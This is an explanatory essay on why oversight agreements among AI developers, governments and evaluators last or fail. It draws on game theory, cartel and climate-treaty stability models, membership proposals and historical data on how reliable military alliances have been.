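# How oversight agreements between AI developers and states hold together

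## What an oversight agreement is and what holds it together

An oversight agreement is a promise by two or more AI developers, states or evaluators to test, monitor, report on or restrain frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A member is a party that has accepted the agreement's duties. An outsider has not accepted those duties, but they still affect it. For example, an outsider might be a small AI company whose customers start to expect the audits that its larger rivals have promised, or a government whose citizens use a model that another government tests.

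Most of these agreements are new, and few are legally binding. On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord). The same month, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. Developers also have testing arrangements with government institutes, and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Without legal enforcement, whether most of these agreements last depends on what each party gains by keeping them, which drafters can influence through the terms.

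### The parties and what each controls

Developers control more than the finished models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's account of what its assessors may see, which includes source code, training data, checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers. Someone who can only question a released model sees very little of this.

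States control law and access to markets. A government can require an audit, forbid a sale, exclude a company from public contracts or take it to court. But a state is rarely a single actor. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists state attorneys general, federal regulators, congressional committees and state legislators among those now putting pressure on developers, regardless of what the White House has signed. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI within two months of the Accord over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" of the company's systems.

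Public testing institutes provide technical expertise on a government's behalf. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. CAISI tests models before release, sometimes in classified settings, and developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model does without them. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But developers take part voluntarily, and CAISI had no permanent legal standing at that date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

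Private evaluators also have expertise, and a reputation for independence that a developer cannot supply for itself, but they have no right of access. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it relies on the companies for access and for free use of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, which worried experts cited in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An evaluator's influence comes mainly from what it learns and what it may publish. The newest form of the role is the embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and practices.

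### Four kinds of promise

A promise to disclose obliges a member to tell the other members or the public something it would otherwise keep private. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the Accord's signatories agreed in December 2026 to announce, by the end of that month, a process for internal controls on their models. But each company writes its own announcement, so it chooses what to disclose.

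One kind of promise is to let outsiders inspect. Under an arrangement that Anthropic announced in October 2026, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to CNA, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may contest in public. Inspection can also be more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works for Anthropic on a lower tier, where it investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish.

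A promise to restrain development is a promise not to train or release a model, or to wait until some condition holds. For example, a developer might promise not to start a new large training run until an outside team has reported on the last one. Crowell & Moring find four layers of control in the Accord (internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee), none of which limits what a company may build. A developer can also call for restraint without promising it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", but the commitment that Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) takes from it is to embed evaluators, which is a promise of inspection.

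A promise to support another member is the core of most military alliances but hardly figures in AI oversight. It could mean lending staff after an incident, or supporting a company that has paused while its rivals carry on. The closest practice is an August 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* describes how the two rivals ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. The companies did help each other, but the exchange was finished by the time they announced it, and it obliges neither to do anything in the next crisis.

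The practical reason to keep these promises separate when drafting is that they fail in different ways. If a developer refuses access, the inspector knows at once, but a forbidden training run may go unnoticed for months. A promise of support can seem reliable for years because nobody has yet needed the support.

### Why developers and states are unequal partners

A government that signs an agreement with a company can also change the law around it. OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with CAISI dating from 2024, and after the change of administration they renegotiated them to fit the new president's AI policy. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Tom's Hardware noted in May that two lawsuits were unresolved and that Anthropic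 had meanwhile agreed to let another department test its models.

A state can also influence the agreements its partner developers have with other states. The US administration asked developers not to give Britain's institute new models to test before release, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

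Developers also have a less visible power, because they can withhold information that the state needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. That gap is partly deliberate. Even METR is not allowed to see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material, and information that a company regards as a trade secret may be what an assessor needs to judge a risk. The limits are tighter at OpenAI. In a report by the US broadcaster NPR, published by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system, and that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free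 to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. However, it is hard for assessors to ask to speak to someone whose concerns they have never heard of.

Governments also withhold information. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that by September 2026 the White House had not published the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalized in August. Outsiders who have not read an agreement's terms cannot judge whether anyone is keeping them.

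A developer that expects the state to use its disclosures against it has a reason to disclose less. If the state suspects that the developer is holding back, it has a reason to stop asking for information and legislate instead. An agreement between them therefore has to give the state some way to inspect the developer's work and the developer some protection for the information it discloses.

### Stability and effectiveness

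An agreement is stable if it lasts under temptation, suspicion and changing power. Temptation is the gain from breaking a promise, such as the customers a developer could win by releasing now instead of after the test. Suspicion can do harm even when everyone is honest, because a member that wrongly believes the others are cheating may cheat to avoid being the last to do so. Power changes when one member pulls ahead or a new government takes office, and terms that suited everyone at the signing no longer suit the party that has grown stronger. An agreement that has faced none of these may be stable, but its survival so far is weak evidence of that.

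An agreement is effective to the extent that it changes what its members would otherwise have done. A pact that requires nothing can last indefinitely without being effective. The Accord's signatories promised, among other things, to have an internal team that checks their safety controls, but Crowell & Moring observes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. Those companies should find the clause easy to keep, and their compliance will reveal little about how they would treat a harder one. A harder clause, such as a pause, would change their behaviour more but also tempt them more to break it. Drafters therefore cannot simply aim for the agreement most likely to survive, and a high compliance rate alone is weak evidence that an agreement is effective.

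### Four terms

Abandonment means being left without the support that partners promised or were expected to give. In 1938 France had a treaty of mutual assistance with Czechoslovakia, but at Munich it joined Britain in letting Germany take the Sudetenland.

Entrapment, the opposite of abandonment, is being drawn into a partner's dispute because of the agreement, over interests one does not share. For example, a man picks a fight in a bar because two friends are with him, and the friends feel they cannot decently leave. Scholars of alliances disagree about how often this happens between states, but the fear of it still shapes the terms of agreements. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that this fear conflicts with the fear of abandonment, because a firmer pledge reduces the fear of abandonment but increases the fear of entrapment.

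A credible commitment is a promise that others expect to be kept because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. A builder makes one by posting a bond worth more than he could save by abandoning the job. Public pledges by AI companies usually risk only their reputation. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's November programme and its choice of evaluators but judged that it did not meet that promise. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the Accord, a looser standard than Altman's promise.

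An agreement is self-enforcing if every member prefers to keep it even though no outside authority compels them to. For example, governments mostly leave foreign diplomats alone, even those they would like to arrest, because other governments could retaliate against their own diplomats. The term applies to the whole agreement, unlike "credible", which applies to a single promise. Even if one member has made its own promise very hard to break, the others may still prefer to break the agreement.

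### Two games

Two simple models from game theory show why parties may fail to achieve restraint even when all of them would gain from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other side does. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain development or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's; the numbers are invented.

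| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. So A races, B reasons in the same way, and they end with 1 each when they could have had 3. Trust does not help, because A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will restrain. The payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 2 points for racing would be enough, because racing against a restrained partner would then bring less than 3.

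In the assurance game, each party wants to cooperate, but only if it expects the others to. The one decisive change to the table is that racing alone is now worth less than mutual restraint, perhaps because a rushed model would also hurt the developer that released it.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two outcomes are stable. If both restrain or both race, neither gains by changing course alone. A's choice depends on *p*, its estimate of the probability that B will restrain. Restraint brings A 4*p* on average, and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A developer that thinks the other is equally likely to restrain or race will therefore race, though it would prefer that nobody did.

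Inspection can help by giving A grounds for a higher *p*. A promise of support lowers the confidence A needs to restrain. If partners' help raises the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, the confidence needed falls from two-thirds to one-half.

Whether the developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what each believes about the value of a lead and the harm of an accident, which is hard to tell from the outside. A developer in an assurance game would honestly say "We would slow down if the others did", but one in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same in the hope that the others slow down. OpenAI's pledge on evaluators, which Altman made in response to Anthropic's, is consistent with either game, and so is the narrower programme that followed. Both models assume two equal players who choose once, whereas developers deal with each other repeatedly, and one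 party to many oversight agreements is a government that can change the payoffs. Repetition matters most, because a member that expects its partners to respond next month to a breach may keep its word today even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that they would notice the breach and that it cares enough about what happens next month.

### The questions a drafter must answer

Anyone who drafts an oversight agreement or judges whether one will last therefore has to answer a series of questions, and the earlier answers limit the later ones.

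1. Who should be a member, and does each member gain more by staying than it would get if it left or had never joined?
2. Will partners give the support they promise once giving it becomes expensive?
3. Which disputes can the agreement draw a member into, and where does its duty stop?
4. What would a member lose by breaking a promise of restraint, and is that more than it would gain?
5. What may competitors lawfully agree with one another, and which of their promises could a public authority enforce?
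6. How will members check that the others are keeping the agreement, and how long could a breach run before they found it?
7. What do the others do after a breach, how do members revise the terms, and how does one of them leave?

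## Choosing the members and checking that each gains by staying

A party's outside option is what it would get by leaving an oversight agreement or never joining. This option is often attractive because the members' restraint makes outsiders safer too, and outsiders give up nothing in return. Economists have a simple test, first developed for cartels, for whether a group can hold together despite this.

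### The test of stability

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry of identical firms. Some of the firms form a cartel and set the price, and the rest sell as much as they like at that price. The members hold back output to keep the price up. The outsiders get the same price without holding anything back, so they always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had already seen in 1950 what this means for anyone promoting a merger, who can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

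It might seem to follow that every cartel collapses. But a member that is thinking of leaving should not look at what outsiders earn now, because its own departure would lower the price. It should compare its present profit with what an outsider would earn beside a cartel with one member fewer. An agreement is internally stable if, on that comparison, no member gains by leaving. It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. If M(*k*) is what each member gets when there are *k* members, and O(*k*) is what each outsider gets, the two conditions are:

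- internal stability: M(*k*) ≥ O(*k* − 1)
- external stability: O(*k*) ≥ M(*k* + 1)

d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that in an industry with a finite number of firms, at least one size of cartel meets both conditions. To find it, add firms one at a time until the next firm prefers to stay out. The answer can be a small number, though. In their worked example the only stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

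Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked the same question about environmental treaties, and much of the later work on climate agreements also finds that stable groups are small. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives a short derivation of this result. Suppose *m* countries join a climate treaty and each chooses how far to cut its emissions for the good of the group. The larger the group, the more each member cuts. If one leaves, each of the *m* − 1 others cuts by one unit less, so the leaver loses *m* − 1 in suitable units. But the leaver also stops making its own cuts, and because the cost of cutting rises with the square of the effort, it saves (*m* − 1)²/2. A member does at least as well by staying only if *m* − 1 is at least (*m* − 1)²/2, so *m* can be at most three. This limit does not depend on the harm from emissions or the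 cost of reducing them, because both cancel out.

Real treaties often have many more than three members, which economists call a paradox. Part of the explanation is that a treaty can attract many members by requiring little of them.

### An example with ten parties

Suppose ten parties, which could be developers or governments, each decide whether to restrain their AI development. A party that restrains loses 10, and each of the ten, including that party, gains 3. No party would restrain alone, because it would lose 10 to gain 3. But each party's restraint gives the ten a total gain of 30, so together they would be best off if everyone took part. Assume that members of an agreement restrain only if they gain from doing it as a group. If *k* members restrain, each of them gets 3*k* − 10 and each outsider gets 3*k*.

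| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they do not restrain) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 | 100 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 18 | 140 |
| 8 | 14 | 24 | 21 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | none left | 27 | 200 |

A coalition of four is stable. Each member gets 2 while each outsider gets 12, but a member that left would get nothing. The other three would be giving up 10 each to gain 9, so they would stop. No outsider would join either, because a fifth member would get 5 instead of the 12 it gets by staying out.

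A coalition of five is unstable. Each member gets 5, but one that left would get 12, because the other four would carry on. Every larger group is unstable for the same reason. A member that leaves saves its cost of 10 and loses only the 3 it gained from its own restraint, so it is better off by 7. The agreement therefore shrinks to four members, with a total payoff of 80 instead of the 200 possible if all ten took part.

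The four stay in the agreement because each is indispensable to the others. A drafter can test a real agreement by asking what the other members would do if one left. If they would carry on much as before, that member has little reason to stay.

An agreement can have high participation and still achieve little. If the benefit were 1.2 instead of 3, restraint would be worthwhile only for a group of nine or more, and a coalition of nine would be stable. Even with all ten taking part, the total gain would be only 20.

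The test also assumes that a member expects nobody else to leave after it does. Harstad points out that farsighted countries may stay in because they fear that others would follow them out. In the example, each member of a coalition of eight gets 14. If one left, the remaining seven would get 11 each, and each would do better to leave too, because those outside get 12 once the group has shrunk to four. The first to leave would also end up with 12, which is less than 14, so a coalition of eight is stable among parties that look this far ahead. However, the first to leave gets 21 until the others follow, so fear of a collapse keeps it in only if it expects the collapse to come quickly.

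### A benefit for members only

A party gains 7 by leaving, so a members-only benefit of at least 7 removes the incentive to leave. With a benefit of exactly 7, a member of the full group of ten gets 27 whether it stays or leaves, and a larger benefit makes staying better. A penalty of 7 on every outsider would have the same effect as a benefit of 7. In AI, the benefit could be access to advanced chips, the right to sell to members' governments, or confidential reports of attacks and accidents.

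A benefit that is too small can do harm. Suppose it is worth 6 and goes only to members that restrain. A party still gains 1 by leaving the group of ten, so that group is not stable. But restraint is now worthwhile for as few as two members, since each gets 6 from their joint restraint and 6 from the benefit, and gives up 10. A coalition of four is therefore no longer stable, because the other three would keep restraining if one member left. The stable size falls from four to two, and the total falls from 80 to 52, even counting the benefit.

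The benefit also has to stay exclusive to members. If membership brings 8 but outsiders can get 3 of that anyway, perhaps because members publish their safety research or because chips reach outsiders through a third country, only 5 of the benefit depends on staying.

Some benefits grow with the membership, which makes an agreement hard to start. Suppose a shared pool of incident reports is worth 1 to a member for every other member that contributes. The pool is worth 9 to each member of a group of ten, which is enough to keep everyone in, but only 4 in a group of five, which is too little. The full agreement would last if it existed, but it could not grow to that size one member at a time, so its founders would have to bring in at least eight parties together.

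Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested a penalty on outsiders in a model of the world economy. Members of his proposed club commit to a minimum price on carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and modeled 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent.

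Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25 a ton, a 3 percent tariff was enough for the club to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 percent tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not get every region to join. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price across the world was lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50. When Nordhaus started the model from the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty without such penalties, the coalition collapsed every time.

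In one of his calculations, the carbon price is $25, all the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join too. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off with a tariff of only 4 percent.

The club fails at $100 because the cost of restraint rises steeply with the target, while the cost of being shut out does not. Being shut out costs even less if few countries join, because outsiders then lose access to a smaller market. An AI agreement with the same penalty could therefore keep its members if it required regular testing, but lose them if it required a long pause.

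Nordhaus made two assumptions that are hard to carry over to AI. In his model, a small tariff makes the country that imposes it richer, so the threat is easy to believe. But a state that refuses to sell chips to outsiders loses sales, and its own chip companies will ask it to relent. He also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, because the treaty would amend trade law to forbid it, and he warned that his proposal could endanger the open trading system. Threats against outsiders have still worked in practice. *Earth stewardship* attributes part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to the threat of trade restrictions on countries that stayed out.

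A drafter who can offer members only a modest benefit can ask less of them. Suppose the parties halve the promise, so that each party's restraint takes 5 from that party and gives 1.5 to each of the ten, itself included. The gain from leaving falls to 3.5, and a members-only benefit of 4 now keeps all ten in. Not counting that benefit, the total gain is 100, which is better than the 80 from four members keeping the full promise. Harstad likewise finds that shallower agreements can attract more participants, so asking for less may be the better choice.

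### A pact that binds only if everyone joins

The parties could instead agree that nobody is bound until all ten have joined. If one party refuses, nobody restrains. Each party therefore gets 20 by joining and nothing by refusing, so no separate benefit or penalty is needed to make it join.

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements (2015)* notes that almost all environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force. Its theory predicts that players who can vote on the minimum will choose the most efficient coalition size, and that a coalition of that size will form. In the paper's laboratory experiments, this mechanism was highly effective.

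The clause fails when the others would carry on without the last signatory. Suppose nine have joined and the tenth refuses. The clause then releases the nine from their commitments, but they would get 17 each by restraining without the tenth and nothing by giving up. If the tenth expects them to write a new agreement among themselves, it will hold out, because it would then get 27 instead of 20. Every party can reason this way, so they may all wait for someone else to sign. In a laboratory, the rules of the game determine what happens when the group misses the minimum, whereas governments and companies can start talking again the next day.

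A drafter therefore needs a reason to believe that the others would stop cooperating. The most convincing reason is that the agreement is not worth keeping without the missing party. For example, if the tenth developer is far ahead of the rest, a pause without it may do little for anyone, and the other nine would not need a clause requiring them to abandon it.

Harstad describes a milder threat that members may want to carry out. If one country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement, so that they can soon negotiate with it again. Under a short agreement, members invest less in clean technology, because in the next negotiations the others will ask a country that can cut emissions cheaply to cut more. Members therefore emit more in the meantime, which also hurts the country that stayed out. In Harstad's model, this threat can sustain coalitions much larger than three countries. But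 it works only while one more member is worth waiting for, because a coalition that is already large would rather sign a long agreement without the missing country.

Requiring all ten also gives each a veto, including any party that would prefer the agreement to fail. A minimum of seven avoids that. If the seven would stop when one of them left, each gets 11, the three outsiders get 21 each, and the total is 140. But every party would rather be one of the three, so negotiations may stall over which parties stay out.

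### Payments between members

Members could also pay a reluctant party to join. In the stable coalition of four, each member gets 2. A fifth party would lose 7 by joining, but its restraint would bring the four members 3 each, or 12 together. If each of the four pays it 1.75, the fifth party is no worse off and they get 3.25 each. But then one of the four can leave, stop paying and get 12, as long as the other four members keep to the agreement.

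Payments alone cannot solve this when the parties are identical. For all ten to stay, each must receive at least the 27 it could get by leaving, for a total of 270. The agreement produces only 200, so no division of it gives everyone 27.

Payments can work if one party cares much more than the others. A government that valued each party's restraint at 20 instead of 3 could pay the other nine 7 each. It would spend 63 for restraint worth 180 to it. The agreement would then depend on that government's willingness to keep paying, which may end with an election.

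Nordhaus left payments out of his club because they give members something new to fight over. He imagines three regions that share a gain of 300 and decide by majority. If they start with 100 each, two of them can vote for a split of 110, 110 and 80. The region that lost out can then offer one of the others a better deal, and whatever division results, some majority will want to change it. A drafter who needs payments should therefore fix the formula in advance and make it hard to reopen.

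### Leaders and states that control chips or markets

Real parties differ, and a small coalition may be enough if it includes those whose restraint matters most. Suppose three of the ten are leading developers whose restraint is worth 4 to each party, while restraint by any of the other seven is worth only 1. Each party still loses 10 by restraining itself. An agreement among the three leaders gives each of them a net gain of 2, and it is stable because if one left, the other two would each lose 10 to gain 8, so they would stop. The total net gain across all ten parties is 90. Adding the other seven to the agreement would not raise it, because each would lose 10 by restraining itself and the ten parties together would gain only 10 from that restraint.

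Climate economists made a similar argument in a column on the economics site VoxEU, which advised governments to negotiate with only the twenty or so largest emitters. The column argued that emissions would still fall if those talks split into two or three competing treaties, but that splitting the UN negotiations into smaller groups of countries would not help.

A state with no leading developer may still be an essential member if it controls something the others need, such as chips or a large market. It can then supply the members-only benefit that the other parties lack. Its influence depends on whether they can get the same thing elsewhere. If access to its chips is worth 9 to a party with no other supplier, the threat of losing them will keep that party in. The same chips might be worth only 4 to a party that can make most of its own, which is too little to keep it in. Using the threat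 also encourages the threatened party to find a new supplier, so the benefit may shrink over time.

### Outsiders close behind

The leaders in this example have a reason to restrain themselves only if their lead lasts. Suppose some outsiders catch up and continue the work the three leaders have stopped. If that reduces the value of each leader's restraint from 4 to 3, each leader gives up 10 to gain 9. The agreement then ends, even though no outsider has tried to break it up.

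The lead may be short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters so that other people can run and modify the models. The gap on Epoch's index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5.

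If the closed developers paused and the open ones kept their pace, the open models would catch up in about four months. A year-long pause would therefore require some of the open developers to join, or a way to slow them down. This estimate is rough. Open developers may progress more slowly during a pause if they have been training their models on the outputs of closed ones. The gap also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap on Epoch's general index at three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to the newsletter, such comparisons test the models in a simple standard setup, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

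Open-weight developers are also difficult to bring in late, because a developer that joins after publishing a model cannot remove the copies other people have downloaded. An agreement that depends on such a developer's restraint therefore has to include the developer before it releases the model that worries the members.

The lag matters much less for promises to disclose information or allow inspections. A developer that lets an outside assessor work in its offices loses little time to its competitors, so it can keep that promise even when they are close behind.

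### Who should belong

The four main proposals on membership differ mostly over which absent party would do the most damage.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for a coalition of democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, describes a plan in which members would coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, with universal participation as a longer-term hope. The shared chips would be a members-only benefit, which should appeal to any country that cannot make its own. Governments that already trust one another may also find it easier to exchange secret test results.

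Ryan's strongest objection is that inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, and some are in countries the coalition would exclude. A biological weapon designed with an outsider's model would threaten members just as much as one designed with their own. The coalition leaves out a party whose restraint may be worth a great deal to members. Cutting off that party's chip supply also gives it a reason to build its own chip industry. Members could still make their own developers safer, but they could not be confident of a pause.

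Others would start with the United States and China. In *The Coalition* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence could destroy humanity, supports an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone can develop it safely. The two countries would probably lead the agreement, which MIRI compares to wartime coalitions between rivals, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Germany. The ten-party example suggests another reason to start with these two, since neither could leave and expect the other to carry on alone.

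However, the two governments would first have to agree that the danger is greater than their rivalry. MIRI accepts that the threat is not yet clear and that coalitions last only as long as the threat that formed them. Its historical list includes only coalitions that formed, so it does not show how often rivals in danger fail to unite. A more immediate obstacle, according to the London think tank Chatham House, is that China cannot accept inspections that give third parties access to model weights and training processes. Chatham House adds that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 is a much smaller step than a halt and removes neither obstacle.

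A partnership of middle powers, such as Britain, Canada, Japan and the members of the EU, could act without waiting for the United States and China. Together these countries have customers that developers want to keep, and some of them make equipment that the chip industry depends on. They could make access to their markets conditional on testing. Chatham House reports that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is some evidence that a large market has this kind of influence.

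The main objection is that middle powers depend on the companies they would be trying to control. Chatham House finds that they worry about losing access to frontier technology and so are less willing to adopt strict rules. They also have much less money than the companies. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. A developer's home government can also tell it not to cooperate, as the US administration briefly did over the British institute's tests. A partnership of middle powers looks better suited to getting testers access than to stopping a training run.

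Ryan prefers open membership because, he argues, the risks reach every country and countries are more likely to follow rules they helped write. He proposes a UN General Assembly process on how to verify frontier AI, in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards. He cites as precedents the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, which included rivals as well as friends. He acknowledges that verification can fail, as it did in 2001 when the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for biological weapons, but sees this as a reason to start early.

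When membership is open, a promise acceptable to everyone may require very little. Chatham House notes that critics made this complaint about the UN's Global Digital Compact and that the UN generally cannot override states on technology. Inviting more parties also does not change what each member gains by leaving. If each of ten members gains 7 by leaving, the right to help write the rules will keep a member in only if that right is worth at least 7 to it.

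These proposals conflict less if an agreement can have different members for different promises. Incident reporting takes little effort and is more useful with more contributors, so it can be open to any state or developer that will meet a common standard. A pause needs the developers at the frontier, those a few months behind, and the governments that can restrain them, so it needs both the United States and China. If either country refuses, the other members can still test and report, but they should not draft a long pause assuming that country will join later.

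## Judging whether partners will give the support they promise

A party can gain from an oversight agreement and still fail to give its partners the support it promised. Membership is usually easy, but support is hardest to give in a crisis, when the other members have problems of their own.

In AI oversight, support could mean pausing when a partner pauses, so that the first to stop does not lose its customers to the rest. It could also mean preserving a testing institute's access when a government would rather end it, or sharing a warning that embarrasses the member who gives it. If someone punishes a partner for keeping the agreement, support could mean defending that partner, or at least declining to take over that partner's contracts. Such promises are still rare, so nobody can calculate how often developers and states would keep them. Military allies have a much longer record, although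 scholars disagree about how to interpret it.

### How often allies keep their promises

Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, traces the statistics on allies' reliability back to two studies from 1980, which found that states had joined their allies in war about a quarter of the time. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell thought this test unfair, because many allies do not promise to fight. Some promise only to consult or to stay neutral, and a defence pact may cover only an attack by a particular enemy or in a particular region. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), they read the treaties, picked out the wars that had triggered a promise, and checked whether the ally then kept it. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, used the same approach with data up to 2003. They found that allies kept their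 promises less often than the 2000 study had reported, and that the rate differed sharply between the earlier and later periods.

| Study | Period | Which alliances counted | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies from 1980 | to 1965 | any with a member at war | about 25% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816 to the Second World War | those whose promises a war had triggered | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | those whose promises a war had triggered | 50% |
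| The same data, defence pacts only | 1816–1944 | 59 tests | 61% |
| The same data, defence pacts only | 1945–2003 | 43 tests | 14% |

The 61 percent follows from Storm's figures. Allies kept 41.18 percent of the 102 promises in defence pacts, or 42, and only 6 of those 42 date from after 1945.

The measured share of alliance promises kept rose from a quarter to three-quarters largely because the definition of a promise changed. If a state had agreed only to consult its ally and then stayed out of the war, the early studies counted that as a broken promise, but Leeds, Long and Mitchell did not.

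The fall after 1945 is harder to interpret, because the strict test of help doesn't suit the later treaties. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count an ally as having fought only if it lost at least 100 people in battle or contributed at least 1,000 troops. But almost all of the two-party defence treaties that the United States has signed since the war oblige each side only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". The United States had such a treaty with Taiwan in 1958, when China shelled islands that Taiwan held. The data record a broken promise, even though the US navy escorted Taiwan's supply ships and the islands held out.

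Storm finds only five occasions between 1945 and 2003 on which a war tested a US promise to defend an ally, and all five appear in the data as failures. Two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

An AI agreement could cause the same argument. Suppose a developer promises to "support" any partner that pauses, and then delays its next model by two weeks while the partner pauses for six months. They could disagree about whether the developer kept its promise, because the agreement didn't define "support".

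### Attackers choose whom to test

These rates come only from alliances that were attacked. Attackers prefer victims whose allies seem unlikely to help, so the data tend to include the weakest alliances and leave out the strongest.

This can distort the results a great deal. Suppose that in 80 of 100 alliances the ally would help 90 percent of the time, and in the other 20 only 30 percent of the time, for an average of 78 percent. Attackers can roughly tell the firm alliances from the weak ones, and they attack 4 of the firm ones and 10 of the weak ones. On average, allies will then help in 6.6 of the 14 wars, or 47 percent. Someone who counted only the wars would think the typical alliance far less reliable than it is.

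This problem has probably grown since 1945. Wars tested 53 percent of the defence alliances active before then, but only 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann suggest that nuclear weapons may have deterred attacks on the most powerful states, leaving mostly weaker ones in the sample. The 14 percent is therefore a poor forecast for an alliance such as NATO. But no one can say what the right figure is, because an alliance may also go untested if nobody wanted to attack its members.

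A government that wants AI developers to drop a safeguard can start with the developer whose rivals seem least likely to defend it. A developer that wants to break a pause can wait until its partners are short of money. Other tests of partners' support are unplanned, such as when a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in a model. How partners behave in unplanned tests is better evidence of their general reliability, because nobody chose the moment to exploit their weakness.

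### Which allies fail

Making an alliance demands a lot of leaders, so those who make one usually intend to keep it. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, reasoned that states should therefore break their promises when doing so harms them little, or when something important has changed since the signing. Her data for 1816 to 1944 fit both explanations. Promises failed more often after a change in a state's power or in how it made policy. Major powers and non-democracies, which she argues suffer less for going back on their word, also broke more treaties.

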